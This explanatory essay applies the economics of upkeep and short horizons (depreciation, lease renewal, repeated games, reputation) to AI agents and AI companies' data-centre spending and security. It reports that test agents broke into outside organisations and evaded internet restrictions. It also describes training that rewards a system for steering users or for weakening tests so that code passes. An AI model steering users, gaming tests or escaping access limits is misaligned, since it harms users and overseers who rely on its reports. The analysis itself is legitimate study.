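With straight-line depreciation, a manager who plans to leave after one year refuses the machine because it lowers her result by 23.3. With proportional charges, the machine raises her result every year, so she accepts it however soon she plans to leave. If the machine cost 120, it would lose money overall. Proportional charges would then lower her result every year, by 1.6, 3.1 and 6.2, so she would refuse it whenever she planned to leave.

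This works much like a terminal value. After a year, straight-line accounts value the machine at 66.7, although its remaining returns are worth 102.5. A manager who leaves at that point gets no credit for about 36 of the 102.5 she passes on. The proportional method values the machine at 92.0, which cuts the uncredited part to about 10.

The owner needs to know only the interest rate and the pattern of returns, which here double each year. She doesn't need to know how large the returns will be. The manager can keep her better information about the total to herself and will still make the right choice.

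A wrong guess about the pattern can lead managers to make bad investments as well as miss good ones. Suppose the owner expects the returns to quadruple in the second year and double in the third. The charges for the machine that costs 120 would be 11.7, 46.9 and 93.9. A manager who stayed for only a year would buy the machine because they would gain 8.3, even though it loses money overall.

Applying the method to upkeep is harder. The company would have to treat each repair as an investment instead of a running cost, and estimate when its benefits will arrive. Managers would then be tempted to label ordinary expenses as repairs to postpone the cost. The method also doesn't stop a manager who is about to leave from skipping the servicing on a machine the company already owns, which could leave her successor with both the lower returns and the large final charge.

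### AI agents that can work or train

Researchers have started to test how payment terms affect investment by AI agents. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces AI-Work, a simulated marketplace for freelance work. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or trains in one skill. It can bid on up to five jobs and, in the standard version, win up to three.

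Each skill has a score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.4, and each training session closes a tenth of the gap to 1. The first session raises the score to 0.46, and ten sessions raise it to about 0.79. Skills don't decay, so training is closer to new investment than to upkeep. Reputation needs renewing, though, because the platform gives older results less weight. Clients choose agents by price and reputation and can't see the agents' skills.

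Under flat pay, an agent earns its full bid however well it does the job, although poor work harms its reputation. Under performance-linked pay, the bid is multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1, so a $10 bid with a score of 0.6 pays $6. The agent then benefits directly from its skills each time it uses them, and nobody has to put a price on those skills when it leaves.

Chiu and colleagues also compared sealed bidding with open bidding, in which agents see earlier winning prices. They repeated both comparisons in ten versions of the market, with different rules for matters such as reputation and choosing bids. These are the average shares of rounds that agents spent training:

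| Terms | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, sealed bids | 15.2% | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| Performance-linked pay | 20.6% | 21.1% | 23.7% |
| Open bidding | 9.2% | 18.0% | 19.4% |

Performance-linked pay increased training overall in eight of the ten versions, but in only four during the last ten rounds. The measure of clients' benefit improved in every version, from 0.31 to 0.66 on average. The extra training can't explain most of this improvement, although Chiu and colleagues connect the two. In one version, agents trained less under performance-linked pay (19.2% of rounds instead of 25.0%), yet the clients' benefit rose from 0.30 to 0.67.

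Open bidding clearly lowered prices. In the last ten rounds, it reduced the average winning bid from 71% of the client's posted budget to 61%, with a reduction in all ten versions. In the main experiment, agents also trained less when they could see prices, but in the wider comparison, average training over the whole run barely changed. Training was lower in the first ten rounds, when agents had the most time left to benefit from new skills. With only five runs of each version, some of these differences may be due to chance.

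Training didn't drop sharply near the last round. Under all three terms, it was higher in the last ten rounds than in the first ten, although with performance-linked pay or open bidding it was slightly below the average for the whole run. However, the agents didn't know which round was the last, like the farmer whose lease might end in any year. They were told that the game had a 1% chance of ending in each round, although it always ran for 100. One agent reasoned that if the game might end soon, earning cash would be better than training, which suggests that announcing the last round could change its behaviour.

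Even the low training rates aren't clear evidence of neglect. In the comparison of eight language models, mostly from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B trained in 2.9% of rounds and won the largest share of the market by bidding low. In the standard version, agents that bid but won nothing also got a free training session, so they could improve without choosing to train.

A simulated recession came closer to Holmström and Milgrom's remedy. For ten rounds at a time, the experimenters cut job budgets to $1 and made jobs scarce. Agents prompted to assess themselves, study rivals and plan ahead trained in 8.9% of normal rounds and 25.3% of recession rounds. For agents with a simpler prompt, the figures were 2.3% and 14.0%. The results varied widely between runs, but the increase makes sense because an agent gives up little by training when there is hardly any paid work. A permanent pay cut might not have the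 same effect, because it would also reduce what the new skills could earn later.

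## Renewal, reputation and repeated play

Jacoby and Mansuri concluded that tenants in Pakistan spread less manure mainly because landlords couldn't fully commit to keeping them. A tenant who hopes for another lease has a reason to look after the land in the last year of her current one, even if nobody pays her for its condition.

### What a chance of renewal is worth

Suppose the ditch-clearing farmer is in the last year of her lease. Clearing a stretch costs £1,000 and earns her nothing before the lease ends. Another lease would be worth £20,000 to her, and the chance that the landlord offers one is 70% if he finds the ditch clear and 60% if he doesn't. If she discounts next year's payoffs by 0.9, clearing is worth

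0.1 × 0.9 × £20,000 = £1,800

so she comes out £800 ahead. She would still do the work if it raised her chances by only six percentage points.

The £20,000 is the difference between the new lease and her next-best option. If the landlord charges so much rent that she would do equally well on another farm, renewal is worth nothing to her and she leaves the ditch alone. For her to maintain the ditch, the new lease has to be worth at least £11,100 more than her next-best option. That is a lot for a landlord to give up for one £1,000 job, so renewal is a cheap incentive mainly when both sides would gain from renewing anyway.

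The landlord also has to notice the work. If he chooses tenants by this year's profit, clearing the ditch could even count against the farmer. A ten-percentage-point fall in her chance of renewal would cost her £1,800 on top of the £1,000.

Expecting to stay can be enough even if the landlord never looks at the ditches. Over a further twenty-year lease, a stretch she clears now would earn her £2,635, counting every year in full. If her chance of renewal is p, each working stretch is worth 2.635p to her at the end of the old lease, in thousands of pounds. This takes the place of the landlord's payment s in the earlier formula:

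v(n) = 3 + (2.635p − 3)·0.9ⁿ

With no chance of renewal, the tenant skips her last four ditch clearings. A 10% chance is enough for her to do one of them, and a 25% chance is enough for two. At 38% she clears every year. This assumes that the landlord won't respond to well-kept ditches by raising the rent.

However, renewal may only postpone the neglect. If the farmer plans to retire after her second lease, she will stop clearing four years before it ends.

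### When a rival may take over the asset

In the 1960s and 1970s, some economists argued that governments should auction the right to run a monopoly, such as a cable television network, and repeat the auction every few years to keep the operator efficient. Oliver Williamson warned in 1976 that an operator who might lose the next auction would invest too little. The economists Laffont and Tirole modeled this dispute in *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity* (1988) and explained the model more plainly in *Managerial Switching and Myopia* (1987).

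The model has two periods. The incumbent company can spend an amount I in the first period to cut costs by g(I) in the second. The owner sees only total costs, so it can't tell investment from inefficiency or bad luck. The company bears a share K₁ of its costs in the first period and K₂ in the second. With probability p it keeps the contract. Otherwise a rival takes over and gets the lower costs without paying for them. With a discount factor of δ, the two sides want different things:

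- the owner wants to maximise δ·g(I) − I
- the incumbent maximises p·δ·K₂·g(I) − K₁·I

If K₁ and K₂ are equal and renewal is certain, these lead to the same choice, because the company bears only part of the cost but gets the same share of the saving. If there is any chance that the company will be replaced, its expected share of the saving is smaller than its share of the cost, and it invests too little.

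Suppose a bus company can spend £100,000 overhauling engines, which would save £150,000 under the next contract. At a discount factor of 0.9, that saving is worth £135,000 now, so the city wants the work done. These are the company's own sums under different terms (the figures are invented):

| Share of costs borne, now and later | Chance of renewal | Cost to the company now | Expected saving | Overhaul? |
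|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 100% | £50,000 | £67,500 | Yes |
| 50%, 50% | 60% | £50,000 | £40,500 | No |
| 40%, 50% | 60% | £40,000 | £40,500 | Yes |
| 50%, 62% | 60% | £50,000 | £50,220 | Yes |
| 50%, 50% | 75% | £50,000 | £50,625 | Yes |

The last three rows are the model's remedies, and each has a drawback. If the company bears less of today's costs, it has less reason to keep them down. If it bears more of the later costs, it keeps more profit when its costs are naturally low. Raising the chance of renewal means favouring the incumbent in the auction, so the city will sometimes turn away a cheaper rival. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the owner should use these remedies more when replacement is more likely.

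The rival could instead pay for what it inherits. But the incumbent can distort its investment records, and outsiders can't measure how much care its managers took in choosing the equipment. The English farm compensation Acts raised much the same problem of whether to base payment on cost or value.

The threat of replacement therefore encourages upkeep that the owner can see and reward, but discourages upkeep that the owner can't see, because a rival might inherit the asset. Both effects were probably weak for US cable operators. By late 1986, cities had made more than 3,000 franchise renewal decisions and expelled only five operators, according to figures that Laffont and Tirole cite. With renewal so likely, operators kept nearly all the benefit of their investments but had little to fear from letting the service decline.

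### How a known last round unravels cooperation

So far only one side has had a choice, but often both sides have to do their share, as when the farmer clears the ditches and the landlord maintains the main drain they empty into. Suppose each gets 3 a year if both do their share and 1 if neither does. If only one does, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. In this situation, called the *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by skimping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both do their share than if neither does.

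In the last year of the lease, neither the landlord nor the tenant has anything to lose by skimping on upkeep, so both skimp. They also skimp the year before, because good behaviour then can't change what will happen in the last year. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so even on a hundred-year lease neither does any upkeep.

An uncertain end avoids this. Suppose there is always a chance c of another year, and each side cooperates until the other skimps, then never cooperates again. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − c) in total and skimping is worth 5 + c/(1 − c), so cooperating is at least as good if c is 0.5 or more.

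The uncertainty can be much smaller than this. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from *common knowledge* of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, know that the other knows it, and so on.

Cooperation can also survive a known end if the last round has more than one stable outcome. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, a long enough series of rounds can approximate almost any average result that is feasible and gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves alone. Smith (1995) later worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for a result of this type. A small example shows why it works. The farmer and landlord can now do full work, do the minimum or call in their lawyers. The table gives the farmer's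 payoffs, and the landlord's follow the same pattern:

| | Landlord does full work | Landlord does the minimum | Landlord calls lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer does full work | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmer does the minimum | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Farmer calls lawyers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last year, two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Either both do the minimum and get 3 each, or both call lawyers and get 1 each. They can therefore agree to do the minimum in the last year if both did full work the year before, and to call lawyers otherwise. Full work in the second-to-last year then earns the farmer 4 + 3 = 7 over the two years, while skimping earns her 5 + 1 = 6.

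The farmer still does only the minimum in the last year, when a tenant has least reason to care, so the threat works in every year but that one. The threat may also not be credible, because once the farmer has skimped, both sides would do better to forgive each other and get 3 than to go to court and get 1.

Doubt about the other player can have a similar effect. In experiments, people often cooperate for a while in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, although the theory predicts that they never will. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) suggests that they do so because they may be unsure of each other's options, motives or behaviour.

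Go back to the simpler game, and suppose the farmer thinks there is a chance q that the landlord is a stickler, who does his share until she skimps and never again afterwards. If he isn't, he skimps from the start. With n years left, doing her share in the first year gains her 2n − 2 if he is a stickler and costs her 1 if he isn't. It is worth trying if

q ≥ 1/(2n − 1)

With two years left, the tenant will cooperate only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the landlord is a stickler. With ten years left, about 5% is enough, and with fifty years, 1%. A selfish landlord who knows this has a reason to act like a stickler, because the tenant will then go on cooperating for years. The pretence stops being worthwhile in the final years, so upkeep would still tend to fail then.

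### Organisations that outlive their members

A hospital or law firm can last for centuries even though everyone who works there eventually retires. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) explains how such an organisation can get work out of people who will soon leave.

Suppose each member serves for two years, and every year one junior serves alongside one senior. The junior can do a job that takes effort worth 3 to her and gives each of them a benefit worth 2. The senior won't do the job because she is about to leave. A junior who does it loses 1 this year. Next year she will be the senior, and the new junior will do the job if she did it herself. She then gains 2 and ends up 1 ahead. If she shirks, the new junior does nothing for her and she gets 0.

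No member looks more than two years ahead, yet the work gets done every year. This works only if new members know who did their share and the organisation lasts. If everyone knows that a certain junior will be the last, she won't work. Her senior will get nothing from her and so has no reason to work the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier member. The example also fits Cremer's finding that it can be best to give the youngest members the hardest jobs, since they have the most to gain from staying in good standing. As Messner and Polborn (2003) summarise the result, almost complete cooperation is possible when the institution lives forever.

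Real people seem less reliable. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared laboratory groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both members together. When one member stayed on, new members responded to the group's history, but not enough to raise cooperation by much. Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2015) ran experiments on decisions with lasting effects, like those that damage the climate or deplete a species. The problems were harder to solve when the decision-makers changed from one generation to the next. This was partly because people had limited reason to care about their successors, but some difficulty remained even when the experimenters fully aligned the generations' incentives.

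A series of AI agents working on the same program looks a bit like Cremer's organisation, with the important difference that later agents can't reward earlier ones for tidy code or punish them for a mess. In Orlanski and colleagues' coding tests, each session inherits the files from the one before, but the session that wrote them gets nothing back.

### Selling a good name

An owner who is about to retire can benefit from the business's later years by selling it, because the sale price gives its reputation a terminal value. Suppose a baker plans to sell her bakery at the end of the year. Cheaper flour would save her £5,000, but there is a 40% chance that customers would notice and complain, which would cut the price of the bakery's name from £50,000 to £30,000. The expected loss on the sale is £8,000, more than the saving, so she keeps buying good flour.

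In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Tadelis modelled a market for firms whose only asset is their name. Customers can't tell good owners from bad ones and don't see when a firm changes hands. People will then buy and sell names even if everyone has a finite horizon. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Tadelis added a choice of effort and found that owners near retirement work as hard as young ones because they want a good price for the name. But if customers can see that a firm has changed hands, the market for names may collapse.

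The secrecy that keeps the price up also misleads customers. In the 1999 model, some good names always go to bad owners. The baker's buyer might use the cheap flour himself and still profit from her reputation for a while. Filipovich (2000) examined several economies with a finite number of overlapping generations and imperfectly informed buyers, and found that trade in names didn't improve what customers got and could make it worse. The name's price also reflects only the upkeep that customers notice before the sale, so the baker has less reason to repair an oven that will fail the following spring.

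### Language models in repeated games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros tested how language models respond to the chance that a game will end. They used the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every tournament in the main comparison began with two copies each of ten classic computer strategies and two language models, for a total of 24 players. One classic strategy was *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

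Each player met all the others. The researchers then gave more places to high-scoring strategies and fewer to low-scoring ones, and repeated the process for five phases in total. Before every move, the models received the rules, the history of the match and the exact chance that it would end after each round.

These are the shares of moves on which each model cooperated:

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance | 75% chance |
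|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |

With these payoffs, steady cooperation can be worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, as it is in the first two columns but not the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly in line with the theory, and by the end of the 75% tournament it held 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating and had no places left by the third phase.

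GPT-4o-mini's increase to 96% may just reflect a habit of opening with cooperation. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has had a chance to defect. This also makes Gemini's result more convincing, because Gemini must have been defecting from the first move, when it had nothing to retaliate against.

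The models wrote a short explanation for nearly every move, often mentioning how long the match might last. One Gemini model was playing against a forgiving version of tit for tat, with a 25% chance of the match ending after each round. It defected, citing the 25% chance as a reason to put short-term points first. But assuming it had also defected on the previous move, cooperating for the rest of the match would have earned it about 9 points on average, compared with less than 6 for defecting. Gemini didn't know its opponent's strategy, so its choice was understandable, but defecting was probably the wrong decision even with a horizon that short. An agent could neglect upkeep in the same way if it knows that its job might end and overestimates how much this matters.

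Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each combination of models and ending chance only once, and the models were small even by 2025 standards. The mix of opponents also changed as strategies died out, so the ending chance wasn't the only difference between tournaments. Three companies' models later played each other, one classic strategy and a random player at a 10% chance of ending, and all three cooperated on more than 92% of their moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash had cooperated on only 85% of its moves against the wider field, so cooperation depended on the opponents as well as the horizon.

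Goodwill between players is somewhat like a long-lived asset, since one defection can ruin it for the rest of a match. But nothing in the game wears out by itself, so the models had no regular upkeep to do.

### When training rewards later steps by accident

The players in these games were told their horizon. An AI system can also pick up a longer horizon from its training procedure without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, in which a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, identifies several ways this can happen.

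These are the learner's rewards in that test:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so it has the same structure as upkeep. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, which makes each step count like a separate episode, although the effect of the last move carries over. With an ordinary training method, the learner defected, as the researchers intended.

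The learner often cooperated when the researchers added *population-based training*, which many developers use to tune settings. This method trains several copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, making small random changes to their settings. A copy that happens to cooperate a lot creates good conditions for itself, so it gets higher rewards and is more likely to survive the next selection. Selection therefore favours actions with later benefits, even though each copy's own learning doesn't take the future into account. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made cooperation more common.

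Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off. The researchers suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so at the moment of selection its cooperation coincides with the good reward from the earlier move. To check this, they tested *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward for each action from experience, without any selection. With γ again at zero, the learner still settled into cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because it credited its current cooperation with the results of its past cooperation.

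They also replaced population-based training with a different outer procedure that adjusted the learner to increase its total reward. This also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one step. A long horizon can therefore enter training either because a procedure adds up rewards over time or because it fails to separate the effects of earlier actions from those of the current one.

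Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to another copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for the next learner to arrive, which helps a competitor survive selection. The researchers say this removes a learner's incentive to "invest" in its environment. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where up to about 20% of moves were still cooperative.

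### Upkeep and steering

Removing that incentive can make sense even when the goal is better upkeep, because a learner that benefits from later conditions can also gain by *steering*, which means changing those conditions so that later rewards come more easily.

Another test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* shows this. The learner has to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for both is always zero. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes that prediction worse but makes the other number easier to predict at the next step. The learner guessed close to zero with ordinary training, but often guessed more than 0.5 for that number with population-based training.

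The researchers also simulated a news service that recommends articles and tries to predict which ones people will click. Showing someone an article increases their interest in that topic, and people who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and drove some types of user away sooner. Only learners with accuracy above 60% changed users' interests more than ordinary training did. If more capable systems are generally better at finding opportunities to change users' interests, weak ones could pass a test that stronger ones would fail. Context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

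Keeping customers satisfied is upkeep, and replacing them with customers who are easier to predict is steering, but both raise the service's later score. A billing program that survives from one training episode to the next would create similar choices for a coding agent:

| What carries over | Upkeep that later rewards could encourage | Steering that they could also encourage |
|---|---|---|
| The code | A clear structure | A structure that only this agent can follow |
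| The tests | Tests that catch real mistakes | Tests that almost any code passes |
| The users | Reliable service | Users who stop reporting faults |

People have similar temptations. Laffont and Tirole note that when the stock market can see a manager's investments, she may prefer projects that only she can run, even wasteful ones, because they make her harder to replace. A bus company hoping to have its contract renewed could likewise maintain its engines perfectly while installing a ticketing system that no rival can operate.

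A developer can remove an agent's incentive to weaken tests by hiding the later tests from it. The developer could also hand the code to a second agent and reward the first for how easily the second makes the next change. The first agent would then have no reason to write code that only it could follow, though it might still gain by making the second agent's job artificially easy. MONA doesn't reward an agent for later results and relies on an overseer to approve good upkeep as it happens.

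## What AI developers build to last and what they put off

The companies that train AI agents are building data centres faster than ever, even though data centres take years to earn back their cost. So short horizons do not make these companies neglect everything that pays off late.

### Record spending on data centres

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210bn in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies also raised their forecasts of annual spending during the year:

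| | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

(The total may mix different periods, because ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* gives Microsoft's $170bn as the forecast for its 2027 financial year.)

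The spending has used up a lot of cash. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4bn left in the third quarter of 2025 after paying for buildings and equipment. A year later they were $45.2bn short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four companies lost nearly $900bn in market value after publishing these results. They largely kept to their plans anyway, as The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports. Managers who cared only about the next month's share price would probably have announced cuts. (Investors were also reacting to slower growth in older businesses such as search advertising, so the fall wasn't purely a verdict on the spending.)

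This is strong evidence against the claim that AI developers generally neglect the long term, but weaker evidence about whether they neglect upkeep. In Stein's model, managers cut the investments that investors can't see, and investors can easily see the $75.8bn that Amazon spent in one quarter.

Accounting rules also favour equipment over salaries. If a company spends $1bn on chips and spreads the cost evenly over 5.5 years, its profit falls by about $182m in the first year, whereas spending $1bn on security engineers' salaries usually reduces that year's profit by the full $1bn. A manager who worries about this year's profit therefore has much more reason to put off hiring the engineers than buying the chips.

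### How long a chip lasts

How far ahead AI companies plan depends partly on how long their purchases last. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that about 60% of AI infrastructure spending over five years will go to computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to construction. He argues that AI chips are useful for only one to three years, although companies write them off over five or six. If he is right, much of this spending has to pay for itself within three years, and many managers wait at least that long for their shares to vest.

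Part of his case is that the chips wear out. He cites an unnamed Google architect who said that chips in use 60–70% of the time last one or two years, or three at most. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper that makes the same case at greater length, claims several independent sources for the short lifespan, but its evidence of physical wear comes from the same architect. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the architect's assessment, but also cites Google's Amin Vahdat, who said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, Google's own AI chips, were still running at full use.

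Measured failure rates are much lower than the architect's estimate implies. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, collected several:

- At a US research cluster called Delta, operators replaced 0.36% of one type of Nvidia chip a year and 0.82% of a newer type, the H100. This was only six chips in total, so the rates are rough.
- At Oak Ridge, a US laboratory, 27,756 older chips ran at over 80% use for five and a half years. Only 0.4% ever had a serious type of memory error.
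- Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure retired three older models about seven to nine years after launch, although the chips still worked.

Critics often quote a failure rate of 9% a year, based on Meta's records from training Llama 3. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to training, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

The stronger part of Kshirsagar's argument is that chips become obsolete. Nvidia's GB200 answers users' requests four to five times as fast as the H100, so a company with old chips may be unable to match its rivals' prices. However, computing power has been so scarce that old chips have kept their value. In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, according to Feeley's (2026) *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. H100 rental prices had reportedly risen 45% since December.

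The investor Ken Griffin warned that prices could collapse if companies build more capacity than customers want, as IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* reports. We therefore can't use high rents during a shortage to predict what a chip bought today will earn in its fifth year.

### Who gains from a longer life on paper

The companies have recently changed their estimates in both directions:

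| Company | Assets | Change in estimated life |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, January 2025 | Most servers and network equipment | Raised to 5.5 years |
| Amazon, early 2025 | Some servers and network equipment | Cut from 6 years to 5 |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | Data-centre buildings and offices | Raised from 15 years to 25 |

Feeley reports that Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92bn. Microsoft's yearly depreciation on a $1bn building falls from about $67m to $40m. Its finance chief said the new estimate reflected how long the company had used such buildings and expected to use them. But ServerNews cites a 2024 Uptime Institute study that puts the typical life of a data centre at 10 to 15 years.

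Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates of how long they will use their equipment are unreasonable. Companies can plan to keep the same equipment for different lengths of time, and one that plans to sell its chips early should also account for the resale price when calculating depreciation. A company whose estimate is too long eventually has to record the cost it put off. When Amazon shortened its estimate, it also recorded about $920m in charges on equipment it was retiring early.

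These charges may arrive after the manager responsible has left. Kshirsagar gives the example of Microsoft spending $80bn a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. If that $40bn of hardware lasts three years but the company writes it off over six, $20bn is still on the books when the hardware is worthless. A manager who leaves then will have reported $20bn too much profit, and her successor must report the loss. This would encourage a manager to buy too many chips, much as the landlord's payment of £4,000 a stretch encouraged wasteful ditch clearing.

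Spreading a chip's cost equally over its life can overstate early profits, even if the estimated lifespan is correct. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money when it is new. Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $30,000 in its first year, then $20,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000 (invented figures, ignoring interest). Yearly charges in proportion to earnings, as Rogerson proposed, would start at $15,000 and fall to $2,500. Equal charges would be $8,000 a year, so the first year's profit would look $7,000 higher.

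*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) separates the accounting question from two others, whether the chips are a good investment and whether a company is spending enough just to keep up. The last of these is the closest to upkeep. If rivals buy chips that cut the cost of an answer by three-quarters, a company may have to replace working chips to keep its customers. Some of the $210bn is upkeep in this sense, but when technology changes quickly, depreciation is only a rough guide to how much.

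### Renting assets that will outlast the plan

A developer can avoid a decades-long commitment to a data centre by renting it. Suppose an investor builds one for $10bn, and a developer rents it for four years with options to renew. If demand for AI falls, the developer can choose not to renew, and the investor has to find another tenant for a very specialised building. The developer still has some reason to maintain the building, because it might want to stay.

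To get lower rent, the developer could guarantee that the building will be worth at least $6bn if the developer leaves. If the building is then worth only $4bn, the developer pays the investor the $2bn difference. This guarantee is a terminal value, like the landlord's payment for working ditches, but it applies only if the building is worth less than $6bn.

Suppose the cooling system needs a $50m repair that would add $100m to the building's value at the end of the lease. The investor wants the work done in either case. A developer that plans to leave saves $100m if the building ends up below $6bn and nothing if it ends up above, so the repair is worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of a shortfall is more than half. Capping the guarantee weakens the incentive further. If the developer pays at most $1bn, the repair saves it nothing when the building is worth only $4bn, because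 it owes the full $1bn with or without the repair.

Anthropic has taken on more of the risk itself. Its prospectus lists five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom and its financing partners that total about $161.2bn in rent before interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Won't Touch Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO*. Anthropic can't cancel the leases, so it has to pay even if demand falls. But if the chips last seven or eight years, whoever owns them after the fifth year gets the rest of their value.

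A renter that won't keep the chips has less reason to use them gently. This might not matter much, since the chips at Oak Ridge survived years of heavy use. If the lease makes the renter responsible for the software and cooling equipment it will leave behind, it may have a stronger incentive to neglect those.

Leasing also lets Anthropic postpone some of the bill. It can issue up to $42bn in notes to pay rent on its largest lease. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and their holders can exchange them for shares at a discount of 10% or 15%. Later shareholders would then pay for computing power that Anthropic had already used. Anthropic hadn't issued any notes by 30 September 2026.

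Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had about $2.3tn of purchase and lease obligations outside their balance sheets by the end of June 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Nikkei figures cited in Singh's *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*. The companies are planning beyond the next quarter, although landlords, lenders and suppliers bear some of the risk.

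### Security after an incident

Customers can see a new data centre, but they may not learn that a company has neglected security until something goes wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. After another agent got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI paused most work involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

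Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also paused some riskier training for several weeks.

These responses suggest that both companies saw a need for more protection, but they don't show that a short horizon caused the gap. Managers may have misjudged the risk, or nobody may have known that the existing controls were weak. The controls may also have been reasonable for earlier models but too weak for more capable agents.

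The consequences came quickly, which is some evidence against horizon neglect. The break-in interrupted OpenAI's training within weeks, so even a manager thinking only about the next product had a reason to prevent it. But she might have thought it unlikely. Suppose better controls cost $50m and would remove a 2% chance of a break-in that costs the company $1bn in delays. The controls would save the company only $20m on average, so she wouldn't buy them. If the break-in would also cost outsiders $4bn, the controls would save $100m on average and be worth buying for society as a whole. The company would then underinvest because outsiders bear most of the damage, however far ahead the manager looks.

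The number of engineers that Anthropic moved is hard to interpret without knowing how large a team they joined and whether they stay. Adding 150 people would more than double a team of 100 but increase a team of 1,500 by only a tenth. If the engineers return to product work after three months, the company may have fixed its most urgent faults without changing how much regular upkeep it does.

Monthly staff numbers from before and after the incident would help, especially alongside budgets for security and computing power. Engineers' dated lists of known faults would be even more useful. If engineers postponed repairs more often as a launch approached, and teams with distant launches didn't, a short horizon would be the more likely cause. An auditor could also ask whether the benefits of the postponed repairs would have outweighed the effort before the launch.

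In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects Anthropic to carry out its plan to have outside evaluators work inside the company. If these evaluators see internal lists of faults and can publish what they find, the state of the company's security will be easier for outsiders to see.

Safety research is even harder to assess, because a project may take years to show whether it worked. On the day Anthropic listed its shares in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep investing in safety research, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also said that staff would have to put more effort into checking that the company's systems are safe. Such a clear public promise would be hard to abandon openly. But a company could keep it in name while cutting slow, uncertain research, by counting the checks it needs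 for its next release as safety work.

### A lead that lasts a few months

Competition can make upkeep seem expensive even to a company with a long horizon. Suppose a new model leads its rivals for sixteen weeks and earns most of its profit during that time. A four-week security review would use up a quarter of that lead. If the lead lasted a year, the same review would use up about 8% of it.

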